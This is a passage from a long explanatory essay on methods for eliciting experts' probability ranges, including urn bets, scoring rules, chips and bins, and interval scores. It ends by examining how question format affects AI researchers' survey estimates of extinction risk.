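Adding these equations gives (2α − 1)(t − r) = (2α − 1)(u − l), so the urn's interval is as wide as hers unless α is ½. Subtracting them gives r + t = l + u, so the midpoints also agree. The two intervals are therefore the same, and finding hers doesn't require knowing α. Abdellaoui and colleagues call this interval the *matching probability interval*.

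The method also works if she distorts probabilities, as long as she distorts the urn's and the event's in the same way. But it requires her to put the same weight on the worst case in both bets. The researchers compare this requirement to the usual assumption that a person values money in the same way whatever she is betting on.

That assumption is least likely to hold for experts, who may enjoy betting on their own subject. Suppose the engineer's true interval is 10–30%, but she puts a weight α of 0.8 on the worst case when betting on urns and 0.6 when betting on her own bridge. She values a ticket on the bridge opening at 0.18 and one against it at 0.78. The urn that matches both has a chance of red between about 17% and 23%, so her interval appears to be a third of its true width. In general, the measured width is the true width multiplied by (2α − 1) for the event and divided by (2α −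 1) for the urn.

### Finding the urn

To find the right urn, the interviewer asks two questions about each candidate. Suppose the engineer has α = 0.8 for both kinds of bet, so that the bridge tickets are worth 0.14 and 0.74 to her. A shortened search could go like this:

| Guaranteed balls | Opening on time or red? | Opening late or blue? | What the interviewer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 red, 50 blue | red | late | The urn is too favourable to red |
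| 0 red, 60 blue | on time | late | Her interval lies within 0–40% |
| 18 red, 78 blue | red | blue | Her interval contains 18–22% |
| 9 red, 69 blue | on time | late | Her interval lies within 9–31% |

If she prefers the same option both times, whether the urn or the bridge, that option leaves less unknown than the other. This holds when α is above ½, which the researchers consider typical. After four urns, her lower limit must be between 9% and 18% and her upper limit between 22% and 31%.

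In the experiments, the computer stopped once it had located the limits to within 0.15, or to within 0.05 if the participant seemed to have a single probability. It also stopped after 12 urns, or 24 choices. When the answers were ambiguous, it moved towards urns with fully known contents, so any resulting errors should have made people look more certain than they were.

The participant then saw a scrollbar whose red and blue cursors were set to the interval from the search. Each cursor controlled the guaranteed number of balls of its colour. When she moved the red cursor, the number of blue balls stayed fixed, and the screen showed whether she would bet on the event or on red at each setting. She could change any choice by clicking the other bet. She had to go through both colours before confirming her answer, which was accurate to one ball in 100.

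Only confirmed choices counted for payment. The computer picked one event, one colour and one cursor setting at random, and the participant received the bet she had chosen for that combination. The bet paid €20 or nothing, on top of a fixed €10. If she had chosen the urn, she counted out the guaranteed balls herself, and the remaining balls came from urns of unknown composition.

This gives her no reason to lie on any single choice. But the position of the blue cursor affects which urns she can win when the computer picks red, and the position of the red cursor affects which urns she can win when it picks blue. Using the engineer's values from the search and assuming that every setting is equally likely, I calculate that an honest report of 10–30% is worth as much to her as a 48% chance of the prize, while claiming 0–100% is worth as much as a 60% chance.

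Abdellaoui and colleagues show that a participant who reasons this way should always report 0%, 100% or the full range from 0% to 100%. Nobody did this for every event, and only one participant did it for more than half. Participants who only partly understood the strategy could have distorted their answers less obviously, but few seem to have noticed it at all.

### Bags, temperatures and exam marks

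The researchers tested the method on 233 students in individual sessions of about an hour, each with a video, comprehension questions and a practice round. Another 31 people failed the comprehension check and did not continue.

In the first experiment, 101 students bet on chips from bags like the one above. They knew the results of 4, 20 or 100 earlier draws, of which a quarter or a half were green. Each student gave intervals for three bags through their choices and stated intervals for the other three on a slider, with no money at stake.

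| Earlier draws | Share green | Median width from choices | Median width when stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 25% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The intervals from choices narrowed as the evidence grew. When half the draws were green, 49 of 51 students gave a wider interval after 4 draws than after 100, and when a quarter were green, 45 of 50 did. The intervals were also sensibly placed. 80% of the time, they contained the probability that someone should give green on the next draw if they started by treating all proportions as equally likely. For example, that probability is 1/3 after one green chip in four draws.

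Abdellaoui and colleagues conclude that stated intervals are a fair substitute in large surveys, at least for averages, though they may exaggerate uncertainty when people have plenty of information. But the median stated width was 0.50 for five of the six bags and barely responded to the evidence. Students who gave wide intervals with one method also tended to do so with the other, but the correlation was only 0.23. Three bags per method is a small sample, and because only the choices earned money, the experiment can't show whether the betting format or the payment made the difference.

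The other two experiments used events outside the laboratory. In one, 80 students bet on the minimum temperature in Paris and Sydney on a random day between November and March. In the other, 52 students at the business school HEC Paris bet on a random candidate's marks in two of the school's entrance exams, which they had taken themselves. One exam was in mathematics. The other required a summary of a philosophical or literary text and had a reputation for unpredictable marking.

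Across the three experiments, 230 of the 233 students had an average width above zero. A single interval one ball wide was enough for that, so the typical widths are more informative. The median student's average width was 0.35 for the bags, 0.23 for Paris, 0.28 for Sydney, 0.09 for mathematics and 0.14 for the text summary. For any one kind of event, at most about 5% of students gave a single probability for every event.

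Of the 52 business students, 35 gave wider intervals for the text summary than for mathematics. Of 80 students, 45 gave wider intervals for Sydney than for Paris, a weaker difference that could easily be chance. The exam result is harder to interpret than the result for the bags. Marks for the text summary vary more, but a student who knew exactly how they vary could still have a precise probability for each range of marks.

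Some students in the temperature experiment contradicted themselves, for instance by giving "at most 2°C" a higher probability than "at most 5°C". At the end, the business students saw all their intervals for an exam on one screen and could correct them. Most of their final answers were consistent.

The temperature experiment also included ordinary matching probabilities for Paris, from which the researchers estimated a median α of 0.80. On average, the matching probabilities for an event and its opposite summed to about 0.16 less than 1, while the intervals were about 0.25 wide. Using this gap to measure uncertainty would have understated it by about a third.

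### A share in the decision

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, keep the scoring rule but add the person who will use the forecast. They start by assuming that an expert prefers one report to another only if it pays at least as well on average under every probability in her interval. Under this strict standard, a scoring rule that never rewards lying has to pay the same for every report.

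Under the quadratic rule, for example, a report of 0% earns €100 if the event doesn't happen, and a report of 100% earns €100 if it does. An expert who considers every probability possible would therefore prefer to say so only if that answer paid at least €100 in both cases, but then everyone else would give the same answer.

Singh and colleagues trace the difficulty to the expert's indecision. She has no rule for weighing the probabilities in her interval, so she can't rank the reports she might make. They let the decision-maker supply the rule. For example, the city might announce that it will average the two ends of her range, choose the best action for that average, and pay her a fixed fee plus a share of the benefit. If she judges her possible payments by the same rule, an honest report leads to the action she considers best.

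She still has no reason to prefer the honest range to certain others. If the city averages the ends, then 10–30%, 15–25% and a plain 20% all lead to the same action and the same payment. So the city draws its rule at random after she has reported, and tells her beforehand only how likely each rule is. Suppose it draws a number λ between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and acts on the probability (1 − λ) × lower limit + λ × upper limit. Each end of her range now matters for almost every draw. If the benefit follows the quadratic rule, and her report is wrong by d at the lower end and by e at the upper end, she expects to lose

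(d² + de + e²)/3.

The loss is zero only when the expert reports both limits honestly. But the incentive is weak. With a top payment of €100, an engineer who believes the probability is 10–30% but reports 20% loses 33 cents.

The proof assumes that she judges each draw by the same rule the city draws, and the result fails without this assumption. If she always judges by the midpoint of her interval, her best report is the single number 20%, because a range only adds random variation to the number the city acts on. If she always judges by the worst case, her best report is the single number 30%. Schervish and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the ordinary quadratic rule, under which a worst-case reasoner reports the number in her interval closest to 50%.

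The decision-maker also needs a different best action for every probability. A city deciding how much insurance to buy might come close to meeting this condition. If it is deciding whether to rent a ferry, it has only two actions, and its choice reveals only which side of a threshold the forecast is on. Singh and colleagues describe the decision-maker's options as a finite list, which can't contain a different best action for each of infinitely many probabilities, so their theorem really applies to a continuous range of options.

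Their work is mathematical, and they leave applications in machine learning for later. The scheme may suit a forecasting program better than a person, because the program's designers can make it evaluate each draw by the announced rule.

Schervish and colleagues suggest another way around the impossibility result: asking the expert for every number she would be content to report under an ordinary scoring rule. If she accepts each number that is best under at least one of her probabilities, her list is exactly her set of probabilities. The list can have a gap, as when she thinks a coin lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time. But the rule pays her for only one number, so she has no financial reason to give the full list.

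### What a busy expert could do

The urn method has better evidence, but it is slow. In about an hour, including instructions, the business students gave ten intervals and the students with the bags gave three, along with their stated answers. A senior researcher with fifteen minutes would have time for little more than the practice round. An urn of 100 balls is also too coarse for rare events. To distinguish 0.1% from 0.5%, the interviewer would need at least 1,000 balls, and the expert would have to be able to picture them.

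Under the scheme of Singh and colleagues, the expert can answer in almost no time because she just states a range. Explaining the scheme to her would take much longer, and she would have to accept a randomly drawn rule as her own for a few cents. The scheme also needs a decision-maker who can measure the forecast's benefit and share it.

Abdellaoui and colleagues expect that simpler versions of their method, with fewer questions, could work outside the laboratory, and they note that decision analysts often use bets without paying for them. An interviewer could let the expert state a range and then test it with two urns. If the engineer says 10–30%, the interviewer describes one urn with at least 15 red balls and 75 blue ones, where the chance of red is 15–25%, and another with at least 5 red and 65 blue, where it is 5–35%. If her range is honest and α is above ½, she should prefer the first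 urn to the bridge in both bets, and the bridge to the second urn in both bets. An engineer who really believes 18–22%, and widened her range to be safe, would prefer the bridge to the first urn in both bets.

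## Asking for ranges without bets

If there isn't time even for two urns, an interviewer can ask the expert for a range. This takes a minute and needs no money, but "range" can mean two things. The engineer might give a range of probabilities, saying that the bridge has a 10–30% chance of opening by 31 December. Or she might give a range of dates, saying that she is 80% sure it will open between mid-November and the end of next August. Statisticians call the second answer a *credible interval*, a range for an unknown quantity together with the probability that the range contains it.

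An analyst can check credible intervals by counting. If an expert gives 80% intervals for 50 opening dates, about 40 of the dates should fall inside them. The analyst can't check a probability range this way, because a bridge either opens on time or doesn't, and neither result is inside or outside 10–30%. Even if the expert gives that range for 100 bridges and 20 open on time, the result fits 19–21% and 0–100% as well as it fits 10–30%.

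An expert who gives a wide credible interval can still be sure of the probabilities. Someone about to roll a fair die knows the probability of every face exactly, yet she can't give a narrow range for the result.

### A number or a range?

In *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019) tested whether ordinary people have a single probability in mind for an event. They added questions to the 2016 round of the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of Americans aged 50 and over, and analysed answers from 1,255 people who had never been diagnosed with dementia. Interviewers asked people for the percent chance that they would develop dementia, then asked whether the number was exact or approximate. People who said it was approximate could give a better number or a range.

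About 35% said their first number was exact, and 14% replaced a rounded number with a more exact one. The researchers classed 47% as having only a range in mind and couldn't classify the remaining 4%. The median range was 20 points wide, but one in ten was at least 80 points wide.

The ranges seem to reflect missing knowledge. When interviewers asked people how likely they were to buy insurance for long-term care, 42% had only a range in mind. That fell to 17% when the same people imagined knowing they would develop dementia, and to 25% when they imagined knowing they wouldn't. Giustinelli and colleagues also tested whether people say "50%" when they have no idea. Those who first answered 50% were about as likely as everyone else to give a range, and their ranges were no wider.

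The exact widths are less reliable. To explain what a range was, the interviewers gave examples such as "between 30 and 40 percent" and "less than 20 percent", which span 10 and 20 points. More than 60% of the people with ranges gave one that was exactly 10 or 20 points wide. The first answers were also unreliable, since 31% of those who gave a number and then a range named a range that didn't contain their number.

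### The four-step question

To elicit a range for a quantity, many risk analysts ask a question in four steps. The expert gives the lowest realistic value, the highest realistic value, a best guess, and her confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. Because she states her confidence after giving the range, she doesn't have to find a range that fits a preset confidence level.

Experts choose different confidence levels, so the analyst has to convert their ranges to a common level. Suppose the engineer expects the bridge to open 3 months after 31 December, gives limits of 1 and 7 months, and is 60% sure of them. The usual conversion to 80% multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60, which gives limits of 0.3 and 8.3 months. The target level has to be the numerator. Under its own definitions, *Assessing the Risk of a Canine Rabies Incursion in Northern Australia*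 prints this fraction inverted, which would narrow an unsure expert's range instead of widening it.

Even the right fraction is only a rough guide. If the engineer's beliefs followed a bell curve, each distance would have to grow by 52% instead of 33%. An analyst can avoid the problem by asking her to adjust the limits herself until she is 80% sure the true value lies between them.

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) tested the four-step question in three small studies, two with experts on public health and infectious disease (21 and 24 people) and one with 34 ecologists and biologists. On average, ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so 68% of the time, a substantial improvement on earlier studies. In the two studies that compared formats, the four-step question reduced overconfidence more than a three-step version without the confidence question. The estimated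 effect was moderate, at 0.61 standard deviations, but the uncertainty range was 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be tiny.

The four-step question is part of the IDEA protocol, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Hemming, Walshe and colleagues used the protocol in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018) to predict 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, including turtle strandings, coral bleaching and wind speed. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups. Participants answered privately, saw how their answers compared with the others', discussed the differences and answered privately again. The researchers averaged the second answers, so nobody had to agree with the group.

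The groups' averages almost always beat individual answers, and discussion improved both, partly because it exposed questions that people had understood differently. This should also help with questions about AI, where terms are often vague. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security, Artificial Intelligence, and Human Performance Enhancement* used IDEA with 33 participants, although they scored a list of issues and didn't give ranges.

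Analysts also use IDEA to elicit the probabilities of events. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, participants gave a lower limit, an upper limit and a best estimate for the chance that a social science finding would replicate. Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022) point out in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* that the limits in such questions don't correspond to any percentile, so an analyst can't count how often they contain the truth.

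### Chips in bins

An expert can also draw her beliefs about a quantity as a bar chart. The interviewer divides the possible values into equal bins and gives her 20 chips, each worth 5%, to place in them. This method, called chips and bins or the roulette method, is part of SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, which the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed. In SHELF, a facilitator usually guides a group of experts to a consensus (Gosling 2018, *SHELF*), but a single expert can use it too.

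The engineer might place her chips like this:

| Bridge opens in | Chips | Probability | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December | 4 | 20% | 20% |
| January–March | 7 | 35% | 55% |
| April–June | 5 | 25% | 80% |
| July–September | 3 | 15% | 95% |
| October–December of the next year | 1 | 5% | 100% |

If we spread each bin's probability evenly over its three months, her 80% interval runs from mid-November to the end of August, with a 10% chance that the bridge opens earlier and a 10% chance that it opens later.

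The chips give a single probability for every event, including 20% for opening on time. If she thinks this chance is anywhere from 10% to 30%, she can't show that range with chips. The chips are also too coarse for rare outcomes. In an example from RDocumentation, an expert puts one of 20 chips in the bin for 70–80 and none above it. The SHELF software can treat values above 80 as impossible, or use only the 5% chance of a value above 70. The second option is safer because each chip represents 5%, so an expert who thinks there's a 1% chance of a value above 80 can't show it with a chip.

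Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries*, show how to pay for such answers with a version of the quadratic rule. Their 126 students saw a spinning cage of 100 red and white balls and spread 100 tokens over ten bins for the percentage of red ones. The payment in dollars was

25 + 25 × (2 × share of tokens in the correct bin − sum of the squared shares in all bins).

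A student who put every token in the correct bin earned $50, and one who put them all in a wrong bin earned nothing. A student who spread them evenly was certain to earn $27.50. Half the students earned chances of a prize instead of money, which made no significant difference. In theory, ordinary risk aversion hardly affects these reports, although it strongly affects reports about a single yes-or-no event.

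The groups' average answers were close to the true percentages in three of the four sessions. In the other session, 11% of the balls were red, but the students paid in money gave an average of 25%. Three of them seem to have misunderstood the task, including one who put every token above 80% and may have thought she was betting on white. Without those three, the average was 16%. The experiment supports the accuracy of the method's averages, but it doesn't show whether each student spread their tokens widely enough.

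### Predictions with unequal penalties

People often say "I need ten days" but rarely "there's a 50% chance that I need less than ten days". In *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, Eyting and Schmidt (2019) therefore avoid probability language altogether and ask for several predictions of the same quantity, each with different penalties. Someone who says ten days might say twelve if finishing a day late is penalized more than finishing a day early, and eight if finishing early is penalized more.

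Suppose the engineer predicts how many months after 31 December the bridge will open. She loses €9 for every month by which her prediction is too low and €1 for every month by which it is too high. Raising the prediction by a month saves her €9 if the bridge opens later than that, and costs her €1 if it has already opened. She should keep raising it until she thinks an earlier opening is nine times as likely as a later one, which means a 90% chance that the bridge will have opened by then. According to her chips, that is 8 months. If the interviewer reverses the penalties, her best prediction is −1.5 months, or mid-November. In general, if the penalty is a for each unit too low and b for each unit too high, her best prediction is the value with a probability of a/(a + b) below it. Her two predictions are the limits of her 80% interval, which the interviewer gets without mentioning a percentage.

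Eyting and Schmidt compared this method with bins in a laboratory, using five quantities. Participants answered faster with point predictions and found them more convenient, and their answers predicted their later behaviour slightly better. Bins produced distributions that were too narrow, while point predictions showed no sign of this. But for some quantities, point predictions were too high or too low overall, more so than answers given with bins. Participants who knew little were also more accurate with bins, perhaps because the bins hinted at which values were plausible. An interviewer may not want to give such hints, since the experts' answers would then partly reflect the interviewer's own opinion.

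Adding the engineer's two penalties produces a formula called the *interval score*. If the bridge opens between her limits, she loses €1 for each month of the range's width. If it opens outside, she loses another €10 for each month by which the range missed. For a range from l to u and a stated confidence of 1 − α, the formula is

penalty = (u − l) + (2/α) × distance from the range to the truth,

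where the distance is zero if the truth is inside. At 80% confidence, α is 0.2 and 2/α is 10. Suppose the engineer considers a more impressive range, from 1 to 4 months:

| | Honest range, −1.5 to 8 months | Narrow range, 1 to 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Opens after 3 months | 9.50 | 3.00 |
| Opens after 7 months | 9.50 | 3 + 10 × 3 = 33.00 |
| Average according to her chips | 11.75 | 18.75 |

Based on her own chips, the narrow range has only a 32% chance of containing the opening date. A range from −3 to 12 months covers every date she thinks possible, but its penalty is 15 whatever happens, so it is a poor choice too.

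This is consistent with the proof that no well-behaved formula can make honesty the only best answer when an expert gives a range for a probability, because the limits of the engineer's date range come from a single probability distribution and can be checked against the actual opening date. As with other payments in money, using the interval score means assuming that she cares only about the expected amount.

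### Ranges that are too narrow

People usually give credible intervals that are too narrow, a form of overconfidence that psychologists call *overprecision*. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, participants set limits that should have contained the truth 90% of the time, but on average did so only 30–35% of the time. Expertise doesn't reliably help. When information technology professionals and students in San Diego gave 90% ranges about the industry and the university, the experts' ranges were better centred but also narrower. These effects cancelled out, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident.

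One simple remedy is to ask for less extreme ranges. *Health Opportunity Costs* uses 80% ranges for this reason. Asking about each limit separately may also help. *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (Hu and Simmons, 2023) describes an experiment by Soll and Klayman in which this slightly reduced overconfidence, perhaps because people searched their memories twice. Asking for the limits before the best guess, as the four-step question does, seems to matter less. In experiments with American and Canadian adults, the order did not significantly change the width of the ranges or how often they contained the truth.

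The evidence on bins conflicts. In 2010, Haran, Moore and Morewedge found that 90% intervals calculated from the probabilities people assigned to bins were wider than intervals people stated directly, and contained the truth more often. Hu and Simmons suspected that some people put a few per cent in every bin only because the bin was there. In ten preregistered studies, they asked participants to predict football scores or other people's preferences, had some of them fill in bins, and then measured everyone's confidence in their best guess in the same way. Filling in bins sometimes made no difference, but usually made people more confident, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed.

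Both findings could be right, because bins may produce better intervals and still make people too sure of their best guesses. An analyst who needs only the interval can use bins, but should ask for any separate confidence rating first.

Hu and Simmons also found evidence that a narrow range is a poor sign of conviction. They offered 583 American football fans a choice between 20 cents for certain and 40 cents if their prediction came within five points of a team's score. Fans with narrower ranges should have taken the bet more often, but the width of a fan's 90% range was almost unrelated to the choice, with a correlation of −0.05 for stated ranges and −0.11 for those from bins. Simple confidence ratings predicted the choice better, with a correlation of 0.28.

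Replacing direct estimates with choices looks promising. *More-Or-Less Elicitation* describes a computer program that builds a range from the values a person's choices haven't ruled out. In four experiments, it produced much less overconfidence than eight methods that asked for numbers directly. Park and Budescu reanalysed two earlier datasets and found that combining several people's ranges also helps. One of their rules, enveloping, takes the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit. If three experts say 2–5, 4–6 and 5–9 months, the combined range is 2–9 months.

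Ten test questions may identify a very poorly calibrated expert, but they can't show precisely how much to widen her ranges to correct for overconfidence. Dharmarathne and colleagues show that telling well-calibrated experts from others takes far more questions than a real survey can include. With ten questions, an expert whose 80% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time has only a 30% chance of scoring exactly eight hits, while an expert whose true rate is 60% has a 17% chance of scoring eight or more. A commenter in the blog discussion *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) also doubts that any mathematical correction works consistently, and recommends psychological methods instead.

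### Why 5% and not 3%?

Smithson, in *Elicitation*, objects that interviewers who ask for lower and upper limits on a probability give no criterion for choosing them. If an expert gives an 80% interval for a date, the lower limit has a definite meaning, because there should be a 10% chance of an earlier date. "The lowest probability you find plausible" has no such definition, so two experts with the same knowledge could answer 3% and 5% because one of them takes "plausible" more strictly.

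Bets help distinguish one lower limit from another. If the expert's lower limit is 5%, she should be willing to pay €4 for a ticket that pays €100 if the event happens, but if it is 3%, she should refuse. An interviewer can use this test without paying anyone, by asking an expert who has said "at least 5%" whether she would buy the ticket for €4. If she hesitates, her lower limit should probably come down.

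The criterion defines what 5% means but doesn't give her a way to arrive at it. Someone who can't decide between 3% and 5% may find it just as hard to decide whether to pay €4. Her price may also be low because she dislikes unknown chances or suspects a trick.

Evidence that can be counted can provide a way to check a range without bets, but few questions about real risks have evidence of this kind. For example, the owner of the die with three hidden faces has a lower limit of 1/6 because she has seen one star, and anyone with the same evidence can check that limit.

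A third option is to ask for a range for a probability the expert will state later. The engineer could give an 80% interval for the probability she will state after next month's bridge inspection. Because this is a credible interval for a quantity, an analyst can score it and, over many such questions, count how often the intervals contain her later answers. The interval shows how much she expects the inspection to change her mind, but not any doubt that the inspection won't resolve. She also controls the later answer, so she could adjust it to make her forecast look good.

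## What AI researchers are asked now

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask for one probability or one year per question, rarely a range, and the organisers publish the median or mean. Small changes in a question can double that figure. In one test on the public, a different format made the resulting figure several hundred thousand times smaller.

### Four questions about catastrophe

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 of them, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

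All respondents were told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist at some point, meaning machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%. Some people may have put a few per cent there only because the category was on the list, as Hu and Simmons suspected of people who fill in bins.

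AI Impacts also asked each respondent for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It used three versions of this question and assigned them at random:

| Stated cause | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 51% |
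| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more likely than the broader event. Yet its median estimate is twice as high. A researcher who bought a ticket on the narrower event at 0.10 and sold one on the broader event at 0.05 would lose at least 0.05 whatever happened. We can't tell whether any respondent would have made both trades, because each saw only one version of the question.

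Support theory offers one explanation, since naming a specific cause can bring to mind evidence that "AI advances" doesn't. But rounding also explains much of the difference between the medians. For AI advances in general, at least half of the respondents answered 5% or less and 47% answered 10% or more, so at most about 3% chose a number in between. Someone who thinks the probability is 7% presumably writes 5% or 10%. So a small increase in the share answering 10% or more, here from 47% to 51%, is enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

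The same kind of jump may have exaggerated a change over time. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) reports a survey that the project ran in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median probability of extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general was 10%, up from 5% in 2023.

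Researchers seem to have become slightly more worried, but by less than the doubling of the median suggests. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with about 47% in 2023.

### A year or a probability

AI Impacts also asks in two ways when high-level machine intelligence will be feasible. Half of the respondents name the years by which they think the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance that it will be feasible within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers then fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers.

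In 2023, people who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, while for people who named probabilities it was 34 years away. The results should be similar, since people give points on the same curve in both formats. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier surveys. They don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight both equally, which gives a combined forecast of 2047.

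The wording of the event matters even more. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, the 50% point moved from 2047 to 2116. Portfolio reports that the two dates were 2042 and 2098 in the 2024 survey. The gap is odd because occupations seem to consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job.

In the 2024 preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. People asked about all occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time, which may have made full automation seem harder. They may also have thought about physical work, or about when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told to ignore adoption.

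The gap between the answers people give when asked for years and when asked for probabilities is clearer evidence of a format effect, because both questions are about the same event. Neither format shows how firmly a person holds her view, because the fitted curve, like chips placed in bins, gives a single probability for any year.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting competitions). AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave a median of 0.38%.

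The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. The median graduate gave a 5% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, they showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities, including a 1 in 2 chance of a coin landing tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. The organisers then asked these people to complete the phrase "1 in X".

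| | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | The percentage is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

A ticket that pays €1 million is worth €50,000 if the chance of a payout is 5%, but less than 7 cents if the chance is 1 in 15 million.

The organisers changed the response scale and added the examples at the same time, so the test doesn't show that odds make people give lower answers. Someone who has just read about lightning and future presidents may think an unlikely event should have a probability measured in millionths, whatever scale she uses. To separate the two effects, an interviewer would need two groups using percentages and two using odds, with only one group in each pair seeing the examples. It is also unclear which answers are closer to what people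 believe, because a percentage scale may pull answers up towards familiar numbers and a list of very rare events may pull them down.

An institute employee, speaking personally, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected a weaker effect among the tournament's own participants, since most of the experts already had views on these topics and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. This is plausible, but the organisers didn't test it. Even a much weaker effect would matter. If the format lowered the AI experts' answers by a factor of only 100, their median would fall from 3% to 0.03%.

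AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the result doesn't undermine its own surveys. A researcher who believed 0.0001% and felt she had to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, so rounding doesn't easily explain an answer of 5%. People who have thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines give numbers similar to or slightly higher than those from people who have thought less about them. AI Impacts adds that, as far as it knows, the effect has appeared only once, and that the lower answers may not be more reliable.

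The first argument counts against the idea that people round up a tiny number they have in mind. It is weaker for someone with no number in mind, who may pick one that looks reasonable on the scale. The second argument is also limited, because people already worried about AI have more reason to think about it.

Experts can also anchor on numbers they have seen. The tournament's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, and four of them were exactly 5%. One participant, who gave a 22% chance of extinction from AI, suspected that others treated the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% as the extreme view and didn't want to go above it. That is only one person's impression, but readers can't detect this kind of pressure from an expert's final number.

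### A forecast about forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), its members answer questions every month and include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with good records.

For an earlier LEAP report, the institute asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most closely matched a scenario of "rapid" AI progress, rather than "slow" or "moderate" progress. The average prediction was 23%. The report originally misstated this as the average expert's probability that the "rapid" scenario would be the closest match.

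A critic showed how far apart these answers can be. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she sees a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. If it doesn't, she still sees a 20% chance of that. Her probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361,

or about 36%. If she thinks the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong in either case, the answer is 28%.

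LEAP asked for a share of the panel, which requires another calculation. Suppose the panel has 57 members, and the expert expects 49 of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 11 if it isn't. On average, she expects

0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11 ≈ 20

people to choose it, or 35% of the panel. This is her best answer if the institute penalizes the square of her error, as it does. If it penalized the plain size of the error, her best answer would be 11 people, or just under 20%. (The critic's text says 13 instead of 11, but the critic's results follow only from 11.)

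We can also work backwards from the reported 23% to an expert's own probability of rapid progress. If she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and 20% to choose it when progress is not, an answer of 23% implies that she gives rapid progress only a 4% chance. If she expects 10% instead of 20% in the second case, the same answer implies a 16% chance. It implies a 23% chance only if she expects every panelist to judge correctly, or if the errors she expects happen to cancel out.

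Some panelists may have misread the question as well. It came with three and a half pages of material, including descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later said he had answered as if the question were about the chance of rapid progress. The published average may therefore combine answers to different questions.

The institute corrected the wording in its report but defended the question. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, so the institute couldn't score a direct forecast objectively, but it can count the panel's votes. It also trusts the panel as a whole more than any one expert. Even a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can predict what the others will say. The institute added that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings because several pieces of evidence support each one.

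The critic agreed that the error doesn't invalidate the rest of the report, but wanted to know what the experts themselves believe. A prediction of how the panel will answer can't show this on its own. Someone who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" may think that rapid progress is as likely as not, or that the panelists will answer at random.

### What a second price could reveal

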